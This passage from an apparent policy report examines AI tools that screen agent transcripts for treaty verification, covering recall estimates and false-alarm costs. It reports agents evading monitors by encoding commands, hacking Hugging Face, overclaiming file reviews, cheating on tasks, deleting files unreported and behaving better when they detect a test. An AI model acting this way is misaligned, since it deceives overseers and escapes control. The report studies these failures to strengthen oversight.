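The people who judge the sample must also do so independently of the review being tested. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that recall estimates are otherwise invalid, and that lawsuits rarely meet this condition. A reader who knows that the tool discarded every transcript in a pile will expect to find nothing relevant. Inspectors can reduce this bias by mixing flagged and discarded transcripts and hiding which is which.

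Even an expert working blind is an imperfect standard. Redgrave's team showed its expert the language model's reasoning on documents he had marked as irrelevant. Out of 151 close calls, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, his first reading had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents. Cameron objects that no second expert checked whether the model's reasoning was correct or merely persuasive. Cormack and Grossman report that professional reviewers often disagree. In the comparisons they cite, both reviewers marked as relevant only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them did.

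### An elusion test on the invented lab

Suppose the tool discards 9.9 million transcripts, and inspectors read a random 3,000 of them and find no violation. The reading would take 2,000 hours, or about two and a half days for 100 inspectors. By the 3/p rule, they can be 95% confident that at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%, of the discarded transcripts contain violations. Since 0.1% of 9.9 million is 9,900, the clean sample is consistent with anything from zero to about 9,900 missed violations.

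Whether this is reassuring depends on how many violations the tool found. If people confirmed 8,000 violations among the flagged records, recall is at least 45%, but if they confirmed only 100, it could be as low as 1%. If the readers missed 34% of the violations they read, as Redgrave's junior reviewers did, the upper limit on violations the tool missed would rise to 15,000.

In the earlier table, the tool missed 2,000 relevant transcripts, and a sample of 3,000 discarded transcripts would have a 55% chance of containing none of them. If the lab had one hidden project with 50 transcripts and the tool missed them all, the sample would have a 1.5% chance of including any. To be 95% confident that fewer than 50 remained, inspectors would have to read about 590,000 discarded transcripts, almost as many as they would need to read to find the project by random sampling without a tool. An AI tool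 can greatly reduce the work of finding a violation, but it does little to reduce the work of proving, by random sampling, that none remain.

This uncertainty is usually acceptable in a lawsuit. The US rules of civil procedure require a reasonable search in proportion to the needs of the case, and Ahmadia and colleagues warn against treating any fixed level of recall, such as 75% or 80%, as the point where a review is complete. Emails also tend to repeat one another, so if a company discussed a decision in 200 emails, a review that finds 150 has probably recovered most of the relevant information. Courts can order further searches if a gap is discovered.

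Treaty inspectors may not get a second chance, and the records they miss may all come from the same few projects. A tool's recall doesn't show whether this has happened. Suppose a lab has ten forbidden projects with 1,000 transcripts each. A tool with 80% recall might find 800 transcripts from each project, so inspectors would learn of all ten. Or it might find every transcript from eight projects and none from the other two, perhaps because those teams used unfamiliar terms or a different system for launching jobs.

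A single good transcript could be enough for inspectors to uncover a project, whereas lawyers need most of the relevant documents. If each of a project's 50 transcripts had an independent 10% chance of being flagged, the chance of flagging at least one would be over 99%. Independence is unlikely, though, because a team's transcripts tend to share the vocabulary and working habits that cause the tool to miss them. Inspectors would therefore learn more from the share of projects a tool detects than from the share of relevant transcripts it flags.

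Inspectors could measure how often the tool misses violations by planting mock ones. If it flags all of 300 independent mock projects, the 3/p rule implies, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most 1% of projects like those. The test doesn't require a huge sample of real transcripts, but it covers only the kinds of cheating that its designers thought of.

Inspectors can also narrow the discards using facts that don't depend on the tool's judgement, such as whether a session launched a job. Suppose job records show that only 200,000 of the discarded transcripts come from sessions that launched one. If inspectors read a sample of 3,000 from that group and found no violations, the upper limit on missed violations would be about 200, instead of 9,900. If they read 12,000 and found none, the limit would fall to 50, and 100 inspectors could do that reading in two working weeks. This works only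 if the job records are complete and correctly linked to the transcripts.

### Applying the method to agent transcripts

AI researchers have begun to adapt this kind of review to agents. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure that draws on practice at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, METR and other organisations. The steps are to define the purpose, prepare a database, explore the logs, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automated check, from a keyword search to a language model given written criteria.

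The researchers demonstrate the steps on a simple problem. Agents had scored worse than expected on a set of cybersecurity exercises, and the researchers wanted to know whether some had refused to do them. They read a few transcripts and confirmed that some had. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some of the refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways. The researchers then defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had a language model sort whole transcripts into them.

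On a validation set of 400 samples, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for telling refusals from non-refusals. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. In some of the errors, agents had given up while claiming that the exercise was unsolvable, so the researchers widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include these cases.

Dubois and colleagues also list ways scanners fail. A language model may continue the agent's task instead of grading it, or report something that isn't in the transcript. They recommend asking the model for an explanation and the relevant lines before the grade, which makes false claims easier to spot. They also advise checking records the scanner did not flag and revalidating the whole setup whenever the underlying model changes.

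Length is a bigger problem for transcripts than for emails. Language models can overlook details in the middle of a long text, so Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting transcripts into smaller pieces. In their example, they kept each transcript whole because an agent might refuse at first and comply later. Inspectors would face the same choice, since a person might give the key instruction hours before the agent launches its experiment.

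Some of the advice would need changing for an inspection. The researchers removed incomplete runs from their database, but inspectors should keep them, because an agent could launch a forbidden experiment and crash a minute later. The researchers also aimed to validate on 25% of their data. With 10 million transcripts, labelling that share by hand would mean 2.5 million transcripts and take more than 900 person-years.

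Refusals are also easy to find, because an agent that refuses usually leaves some sign of it in the transcript, whereas a lack of human direction may leave none.

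## How well current models find violations in agent records

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was checking 99.9% of the traffic from the company's internal coding agents for misbehaviour. The model receives everything an agent saw and did, including its visible reasoning, and the more serious cases reach human reviewers within 30 minutes. The model has caught agents encoding commands to get past monitors, calling other versions of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

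OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's staff had deliberately provoked bad behaviour to test the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

### Searches of real transcripts

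At 40 minutes each, one person could read 1,000 alerts in about four and a half months. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised at most one moderate alert for every 20,000 transcripts. At that rate, inspectors at the invented lab would have 500 alerts to read. The count leaves out any lower-severity alerts, but it suggests that a tool can search a whole collection and leave few enough alerts for people to read.

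The figures don't show how many violations the monitor missed. OpenAI's main evidence on this is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, plus some that nobody had reported. But employees report only what they notice, so their cases are probably easier to spot. A monitor that caught 90% of violations and one that caught 10% could both have produced 1,000 alerts. To know which it had, OpenAI would need to plant violations or run an elusion test, which checks a random sample of unflagged interactions for missed violations.

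OpenAI did not know in July that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and it is unclear whether the coding monitor covered them, so the break-in isn't a known case of the monitor missing a violation. The 0.1% of coding traffic that the monitor doesn't cover comes mostly from local or unusual setups. At the invented lab, 0.1% would be 10,000 transcripts, and if a forbidden project produced only 50, they could all be among them.

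The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a smaller search in more detail. It had nine models attempt 71 cybersecurity exercises ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. Staff read some of the failed attempts, compared the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and then used keywords and language models to search a subset for behaviour they had noticed.

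The clearest finding came from a chart of transcript lengths. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. The scans found subtler behaviour in three other models, which had stopped trying and begun asking the user for help or giving the user instructions. AISI accepted the scan results as accurate, so the study gives no recall figure. Almost any method would find a behaviour that appears in about 30% of a model's transcripts, but a hidden research project would be much rarer.

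NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its transcript-review tool found in past model evaluations. It warned that "false negatives are still a possibility".

### Tests with known violations

Researchers can measure recall directly if they know in advance which transcripts contain violations. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) uses coding-agent transcripts that language models wrote based on 127 patterns drawn from real security incidents. In each rogue transcript, the agent leaves its task at a known step to do something like steal data or take over computing resources. A matching clean transcript shows an agent doing the same task properly.

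The main test used 108 rogue and 108 clean transcripts, from incident patterns the researchers had kept out of development. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, read each transcript one step at a time. It flagged 95.4% of the rogue transcripts and 5.6% of the clean ones, which is its false-positive rate. In 89% of the rogue transcripts it caught, it raised the flag within three steps of the first bad action, so a person checking the flag would know where to look.

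Fixed text patterns did much worse. A set of 847 security rules caught 86.1% of the rogue transcripts but also flagged 77.8% of the clean ones, mostly because ordinary code contains the same commands as malicious code.

This test may overstate how well the tool works. The transcripts average about 13 steps, whereas real agent sessions can run for many hours, and Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that the transcripts look cleaner than production logs. Stealing a password may also be easier to detect than breaking the invented rule, because it leaves a visible command, whereas an agent that breaks the rule may submit exactly the same job as one following a researcher's orders.

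A much newer model got lower scores on different material. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) reports how well Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited recordings of agents doing simulated office work. The agents had a browser, a file system and a chat program, where simulated colleagues sometimes pressed them to do something unsafe. Of the 149 test runs, 81 were unsafe. When Claude examined every action, it caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones.

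Auditing every action requires the model to process a lot of text, so the researchers also tried a filter that chose which actions it would examine. The filter cut the amount of text processed, measured in tokens, by 69%. Recall fell to 72.8% and the false-positive rate to 5.9%. On a separate validation set, the filtered version flagged 24.2% of safe runs, but that set had only 33 of them, so all of these rates are rough.

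Some of the filter's misses came from poor records. The log identified two browser clicks by element number instead of button text, so the filter couldn't tell what the agent had clicked. Inspectors would have the same trouble with a host that logs too little, whether or not the host means to hide anything. Other misses came from actions that looked routine, such as a software upgrade.

Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked the audit, usually when the transcript was malicious. The researchers counted every blocked transcript as flagged. Inspectors would need a similar rule, or the tool could skip the transcripts they most need to see.

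The researchers also excluded runs in which an agent attempted but did not complete an unsafe action, and runs where their two sources of labels disagreed. This makes the recall figure easier to interpret, but an inspection would involve many unclear cases.

### Problems that span several turns

A tool applying the invented rule has to connect distant parts of a session. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check that did very badly on problems of this kind when used on an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model scores each conversation, and a separate pass-or-fail gate determines the final result.

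People then read the transcripts. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, two of which the gate had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, none of which it had caught. Many of the problems could not be seen in any single message. In one conversation, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer has to remember what is already in the cart to see the danger.

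The language model recorded far more suspected bugs than the pass/fail gate reported, writing notes about them in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the cart. The model filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice" because the only other headings on its scoring sheet were intent and personalisation. The gate did not use the notes or the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed test.

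The low figure in the title is therefore mostly due to how the developers connected the parts. The study doesn't show how many of the confirmed defects the model noticed, so the model's own recall is unknown. But the same thing could easily happen in an inspection. If the criteria had headings for compute and purpose but none for human direction, the tool might put the decisive observation in a comment that nobody reads.

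### The false alarms from 10 million transcripts

In the StepShield test, half of the transcripts were rogue. Felicia and colleagues estimated that if 8.1% were rogue, about 60% of the flags would be correct. Treaty violations would probably be much rarer than 8.1%.

Suppose 1,000 of the invented lab's 10 million transcripts, or one in 10,000, show a violation. A tool with 95.4% recall finds about 954 of them. It also flags 5.6% of the other 9,999,000, or about 560,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 590 is correct. Because the tool points to the suspicious step, an inspector might need ten minutes per flag instead of 40. At that rate, checking the false alarms would take about 93,000 hours, or 52 person-years, which would keep 100 inspectors busy for just over six months. If the lab had only 50 violating transcripts, the tool would find about 48 and raise about as many false alarms as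 before.

One remedy is to make the tool stricter. Felicia and colleagues also tested o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which behaved like a stricter setting, with a false-positive rate of 0.9% and a recall of 88%. At the invented lab, it would raise 90,000 false alarms, which 100 inspectors could check in about a month, but it would miss 120 violations instead of 46.

Alternatively, inspectors could run GPT-4.1-mini first and have o4-mini check only the transcripts it flagged. If the two models made mistakes independently, together they would catch 840 of the 1,000 violations and raise about 5,000 false alarms. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because if one model flags a transcript, the other is likely to flag it too. In the worst case, GPT-4.1-mini would flag every transcript that o4-mini wrongly flags, and using both models would produce as many false alarms as using o4-mini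 alone.

Inspectors could also use job records to exclude sessions that launched no jobs. If 5% of sessions launched a job, the first tool would read only 500,000 transcripts and raise about 28,000 false alarms. This would not reduce recall as long as the job records are complete.

| Method | Violations found, out of 1,000 | False alarms | Time to check them at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
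| GPT-4.1-mini | 954 | 560,000 | 52 person-years |
| o4-mini | 880 | 90,000 | 8 person-years |
| Both in turn, independent mistakes | 840 | 5,000 | 6 months for one person |
| Both in turn, greatest overlap in mistakes | 880 | 90,000 | 8 person-years |
| GPT-4.1-mini, only sessions that launched a job | 954 | 28,000 | 2.6 person-years |

These sums rely heavily on a small test. A false-positive rate of 0.9% corresponds to one false alarm in 108 clean transcripts. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 5%, which would mean about 20,000 to 500,000 false alarms at the invented lab. To show that a tool's rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would have to run it on about 30,000 clean transcripts without a false alarm.

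OpenAI's monitor raised moderate alerts on at most 0.005% of transcripts, so its false-positive rate at that level must be more than 1,000 times lower than GPT-4.1-mini's rate in StepShield. A lab can evidently tune a monitor until the false alarms are manageable, but it is unknown how many more violations the monitor then misses. For a treaty, those missed violations could matter more than the hours saved.

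### Whether the tool read what it reports reading

All these calculations assume that the tool reads every transcript. A program that passes transcripts to a model one at a time can guarantee this. An agent told to audit a folder may open only some of the files and still report that it has finished.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim. They gave twelve models five review tasks of 100 files each, including a security audit of a billing service and a review of cloud infrastructure. The files for each task fit within the amount of text every model could handle at once, and the billing service took up only 3.5% of the smallest model's limit.

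The researchers used the recorded actions to check which files the agents had opened. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In 52.8% of them the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

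The models misled in different ways. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 5 covered every file in 39 and falsely claimed to have done so in another 36. Grok-4.6 covered every file in 18 and made the false claim in only 8, but in another 54 it didn't mention that it had missed files.

Skipping files led agents to miss more of the defects that the researchers had planted. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had covered every file missed 32.4%. Even when all the evidence for a defect had reached the model, the agent reported the defect only 83.2% of the time. In one follow-up test, the researchers gave a model a mathematical proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line.

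When the researchers required six of the models to delegate part of the review to other agents, the average share of files covered rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. They also asked for a one-page brief, which may have encouraged agents to skim. A well-designed inspection tool could make false claims much less often, but inspectors shouldn't rely on the tool's own account of what it read. They can compare a log of the files it opened with the full list, as the researchers did.

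Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for searching its records. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

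A second model checking an agent's report may also accept false claims. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, had five language models judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Some agents had told a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one. Advani scored the judges by how often they rated a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65, because the judges treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83.

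The judges in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current models. But if newer models share the weakness, a sifting tool might wrongly record that humans directed an agent's action just because the agent said it was acting "as the team requested."

### How often current agents cheat

Newer models may be more reliable. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

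Gray Swan has tested 20 models. The rates below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
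| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

If the models reviewed the invented lab's transcripts in batches of 100 and cheated at these rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would spoil about 800 of the 100,000 batches and Claude Opus 5.5 about 4,100. Inspectors could tolerate this if they knew which batches to repeat or ran each batch through two different models.

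However, the rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a different benchmark and Opus 5.5 about 30%. These results are tentative. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the first line of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark. A tool that behaves better when it recognises a test could do well on violations planted by inspectors and worse on the real records.

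Peralice also nearly dismissed some correct flags. The automated grader had marked certain Fable 5.2 runs as cheating, but the model's description of its work made the flags look like bugs in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the numbers the model said its solutions used were different from the ones in its code.

### Real lab records and a host with something to hide

The closest anyone has come to a real inspection is the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to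 what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

The investigation used about $400,000 of free credits for running models, or around $300 per transcript. At that price, analyzing the invented lab's 10 million transcripts would cost about $3 billion. These figures give a rough idea of the cost of working out what agents did and why, but a first screening would need far less analysis of each transcript.

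The investigators also had advantages that a treaty inspector might lack. They knew that a break-in had happened and roughly when. OpenAI invited them, answered their questions and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out that the earlier data were incomplete. Even so, they couldn't capture all the relevant activity.

None of these studies measured a tool's recall on a real lab's records, using a treaty rule, against a state that was trying to hide violations. StepShield and the audit of office agents used simulated records in which the violations were known. OpenAI's monitor reads real records, but nobody knows how many violations they contain. No government prepared the files in any of this work.

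A willing lab could fill part of the gap by running a test. One team would run experiments that break a rule like the invented one and hide them among its ordinary work, and outsiders would try to find them with a sifting tool.

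## The difference between finding evidence and judging compliance

After a test with planted violations, the outsiders can check a list of which records broke the rule, but inspectors at a real lab have no such list. When the AI tool flags a record, somebody must work out what the lab did, whether the treaty forbids it, and what to do about it.

Proposals for AI-assisted inspection sometimes combine finding evidence with judging compliance. For example, Scher imagines an automated code reviewer that reports "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". That report describes the code and then draws a legal conclusion from it.

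### Four tasks

| Task | Example at the invented lab | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | Find the sessions in which an agent launched a job | Complete records and a good search |
| Classifying | Mark the sessions in which no person's message describes the experiment | A written criterion and a tool with known error rates |
| Concluding | Decide that the lab broke the rule | An agreed reading of the rule, a standard of proof and the host's answer |
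| Responding | Ask for another inspection, impose a penalty or leave the treaty | Political authority |

Language models already retrieve and classify records, and inspectors can estimate how often they make mistakes. Reaching a conclusion about compliance is harder, partly because it depends on several findings, each of which could be wrong. The invented rule has four elements to prove: purpose, compute, the agent's role and the lack of human direction. If a tool had a 90% chance of being right about each element, and its errors were independent, it would have only a 66% chance of being right about all four.

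A conclusion also depends on facts outside the records. A tool can report that it found no message in which a person described the experiment. To conclude that nobody directed the agent, inspectors have to rule out an in-person conversation or a file that the host never collected. The host may be able to clear this up in minutes, so inspectors should ask before they reach a conclusion.

How a government responds to inspection findings depends on matters that no lab record contains. It might overlook a clear violation because the violation was small and the treaty is valuable, or it might threaten to leave the treaty over a series of unexplained gaps, none of which proves a violation on its own.

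### Hard cases

Suppose a researcher writes down 500 combinations of training settings, and a script trains a small model with each one. Most readers would judge the lab compliant, because a person designed the experiment and a script that works through a fixed list isn't an agent. They might change their minds if the researcher had only asked an agent to "find good settings" and the agent had written the list.

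The answer would then depend on what counts as one experiment. If each of the 500 runs uses 10^21 operations and the treaty limit is 10^23, each run is far below the limit, but together they use five times the limit. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches" (searches for good training settings) in its definition of a training run, which suggests adding the runs together. The invented rule leaves the question open, so one careful reader could report 500 permitted experiments and another a single forbidden one.

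In another case, an agent picks the next day's experiments and a person approves the batch each evening. The log shows that the person opened a list of 40 experiments at 17:58 and approved it at 18:01, about four and a half seconds per experiment. One reader would say the person directed the work, because they could have rejected any experiment. Another would say directing the work means deciding what to test, and nobody can do that in four and a half seconds.

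Two models could disagree in the same way, and so could one model given two different prompts. The correct answer is yes if the prompt is "Did a person authorise the experiment?" but no if it is "Did a person decide what the experiment would test?" Peter Lauwers, the judge who chairs the committee behind Ontario's draft rules on AI evidence, gives a similar example in Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026). An AI asked to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would give a materially different result if the prompt were about the worker's lack of productivity.

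More records would help a little. If the same person had approved all 2,400 experiments over 60 days without changing any, the approvals would look like a formality. But the person might have approved everything because the agent's proposals were good.

The hardest case may be a safety experiment that also raises capability. An agent designs a way to train a model to notice its own mistakes, and the model then gives fewer dangerous answers but also becomes a better programmer. The invented rule defines a capability experiment by its purpose, so a reader who relies on the experiment's notes would call this safety research, but one who thinks any specialist would have expected the programming gain might call it capability research.

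Safety research and capabilities research often overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly from safety research and made chatbots much more useful. A host can label everything as safety research if inspectors judge work by its stated purpose. Judging by results instead means that a lab can break the rule by accident, and nobody can tell until the training run is over. Scher treats an unexplained gain in capability only as a reason to investigate further, since it is hard to predict how much a given change in training will improve a model.

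### Checking a list and making a judgement

A tool could check compliance with some rules in the MIRI draft, but others call for judgement. Training runs above 10^22 operations may use only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist", which a technical body maintains, so a program could compare a training method with that list. Article I forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and experts could disagree about whether a paper on memory in language models does that.

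A whitelist still requires some judgement. If an agent makes a small change to an approved training method, someone has to decide whether the result is still the approved method. But the technical body does most of the judging earlier, when it decides what to put on the list and no one is accused of a violation. The drawbacks are that using a harmless new method counts as a violation until the body approves it, and that a lab has to describe the method to get it approved.

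The draft agreement also uses a presumption to avoid arguments about motive. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. The invented rule could similarly presume that any experiment above the compute limit is a capability experiment unless the lab registered it as something else beforehand.

Registration could also help inspectors check for human direction. Scher proposes that high-risk labs register their research plans in advance, partly because this would leave violators fewer excuses. If a named person had to file each experiment's hypothesis before an agent could launch it, an ordinary program could do most of the search for jobs without a filing. However, a person could satisfy this rule on paper by signing 40 filings in three minutes. Negotiators would have to decide how much of the original aim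 they were willing to give up for a rule that is easy to check.

### Whether a model's verdict should count

The parties could avoid many arguments by making the model's answer binding. Human reviewers often disagree about the same document, and an American and a Chinese inspector might do so for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A single model would apply the same reading to both countries' labs. This consistency depends on keeping the model and its prompt the same, and even then the answers may vary between runs. A consistent tool would also repeat its mistakes at every lab.

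Separating finding evidence from judging compliance also allows a faster response. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a forbidden training run only after the lab has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". A council of diplomats could easily take that long to reach a judgment. But the parties could agree that a flag triggers temporary steps, such as preserving records or pausing a job, without counting as a finding of guilt.

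An agreed tool would also have no nationality, whereas the members of a treaty body usually vote as their governments instruct. This helps only if neither government took part in training the tool, which would be hard to establish.

The first objection to machine verdicts concerns accountability. Governments can question an inspector who signs a report, and the treaty body can dismiss one who lied. The head of the treaty body could sign a machine's verdict and answer for it, as a laboratory director answers for a blood test, but the director can do this because people understand what the test measures and how often it fails. To defend a verdict on the daily batch, the head of the treaty body would have to explain why four seconds of approval does or doesn't amount to direction, and would then be making the judgement personally.

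A model's reasons are also hard to verify, because its explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Human judges have this weakness too, and good test results could compensate for it. If a tool had been right in 9,990 out of 10,000 known cases, its error rate might matter more than its explanations. But these tests require cases with agreed answers. Researchers can plant an unregistered job to test whether the tool finds it, but they can't test whether it judges a daily batch correctly, because the parties never agreed whether that counts as human direction.

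If the treaty leaves a compliance question open and an AI tool's verdict on it is binding, the people who chose the training data and wrote the prompt decide the answer. Governments could prevent this by agreeing, before the treaty took effect, on a few hundred worked examples for the tool to apply. That seems workable, but the governments would then have decided the hard cases themselves. The tool's verdict could reasonably settle questions that the parties have already answered, such as whether a job had a registered plan. On other questions, it should only be a reason to ask the host for an explanation.

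### What courts ask of machine-generated evidence

Courts face a similar problem, and US federal courts still have no special rule for it. Expert witnesses who rely on AI have to show that the tool is reliable, but other witnesses may not have to. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin warns that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

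Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by applying the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party presents without an expert, but the proposal has stalled. After mixed public comments, the advisory committee that drafted it revised the text in May 2026 but did not advance it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). In June, the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study (Proskauer, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

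The revised text is still a useful guide to what a sceptical judge would want to know. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. The accompanying note suggests that courts ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should usually find that result unreliable, although validation studies showing a low error rate can overcome this.

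Bellin would instead treat AI statements as hearsay, a category that already covers what other people told a witness and has well-developed exceptions. Furman reports that the committee doubts hearsay rules fit, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Ontario's draft rules leave more to the judge, who may require a party to disclose the system, its training data, its inputs and prompts, and evidence that it is reliable.

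A sifting tool would struggle to meet a requirement for validation in conditions like those of an inspection, since nobody has tested one on a real lab that was hiding violations. Often it wouldn't need to meet that requirement. If a tool leads inspectors to a transcript in which an agent launches a forbidden experiment, they can present the transcript without the tool's assessment, just as police can use a tip to find evidence without presenting the tip itself.

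Evidence of absence is hard for people to check. If inspectors allege that no person directed an agent, their evidence is that a search of the lab's messages found no such directions. No human could repeat that search by hand, so the case depends partly on the tool's reliability. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring the host to show that a person gave directions, which should be fairly easy for an honest lab that keeps good records.

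### The cost of being wrong

Suppose inspectors think there is a probability p that a lab broke the rule. Let A be the harm done by accusing an innocent host and M the harm done by dismissing a real violation. Accusing the host does less expected harm than dismissing the case if pM is greater than (1 − p)A, or equivalently if p is greater than A/(A + M). Inspectors should therefore be more than 80% sure before they accuse anyone if a false accusation is four times as harmful as a missed violation, but only more than 20% sure if a missed violation is four times as harmful. Two governments that both put the probability at 50% could disagree about whether to accuse the host because they weigh these harms differently.

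An accusation can end an agreement even when the accuser has good evidence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, no outside body had the authority to settle the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. A false accusation could also end a treaty that was working. Most of the AI tool's flags will probably be false alarms, so treating each one as an accusation would soon destroy the agreement.

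If inspectors routinely dismiss anomalies as software faults, a violator can use the same excuse. The working draft on compute verification suggests that the parties agree in advance on a normal rate of faults and treat anything above it as suspicious. If most labs leave about 20 flags unexplained and one leaves 200, the difference deserves an investigation even if no single flag proves a violation.

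Both kinds of error occurred in Iraq. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite IAEA inspections, which focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones before the agency strengthened its system. In March 2003, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month and later found no such programme.

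Better technology can reduce uncertainty about compliance, but governments still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections could resolve some of the doubtful cases, but they also created opportunities for spying. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

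Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but how well it would work in practice was uncertain. Opponents assumed it would work well, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Similar arguments would arise over a sifting tool. A test might show that the tool finds 80% of planted projects, but people would still have to judge whether 80% was enough. Someone who disliked the treaty could present every missed project as proof that nobody can verify it.

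### Who decides after an inspection

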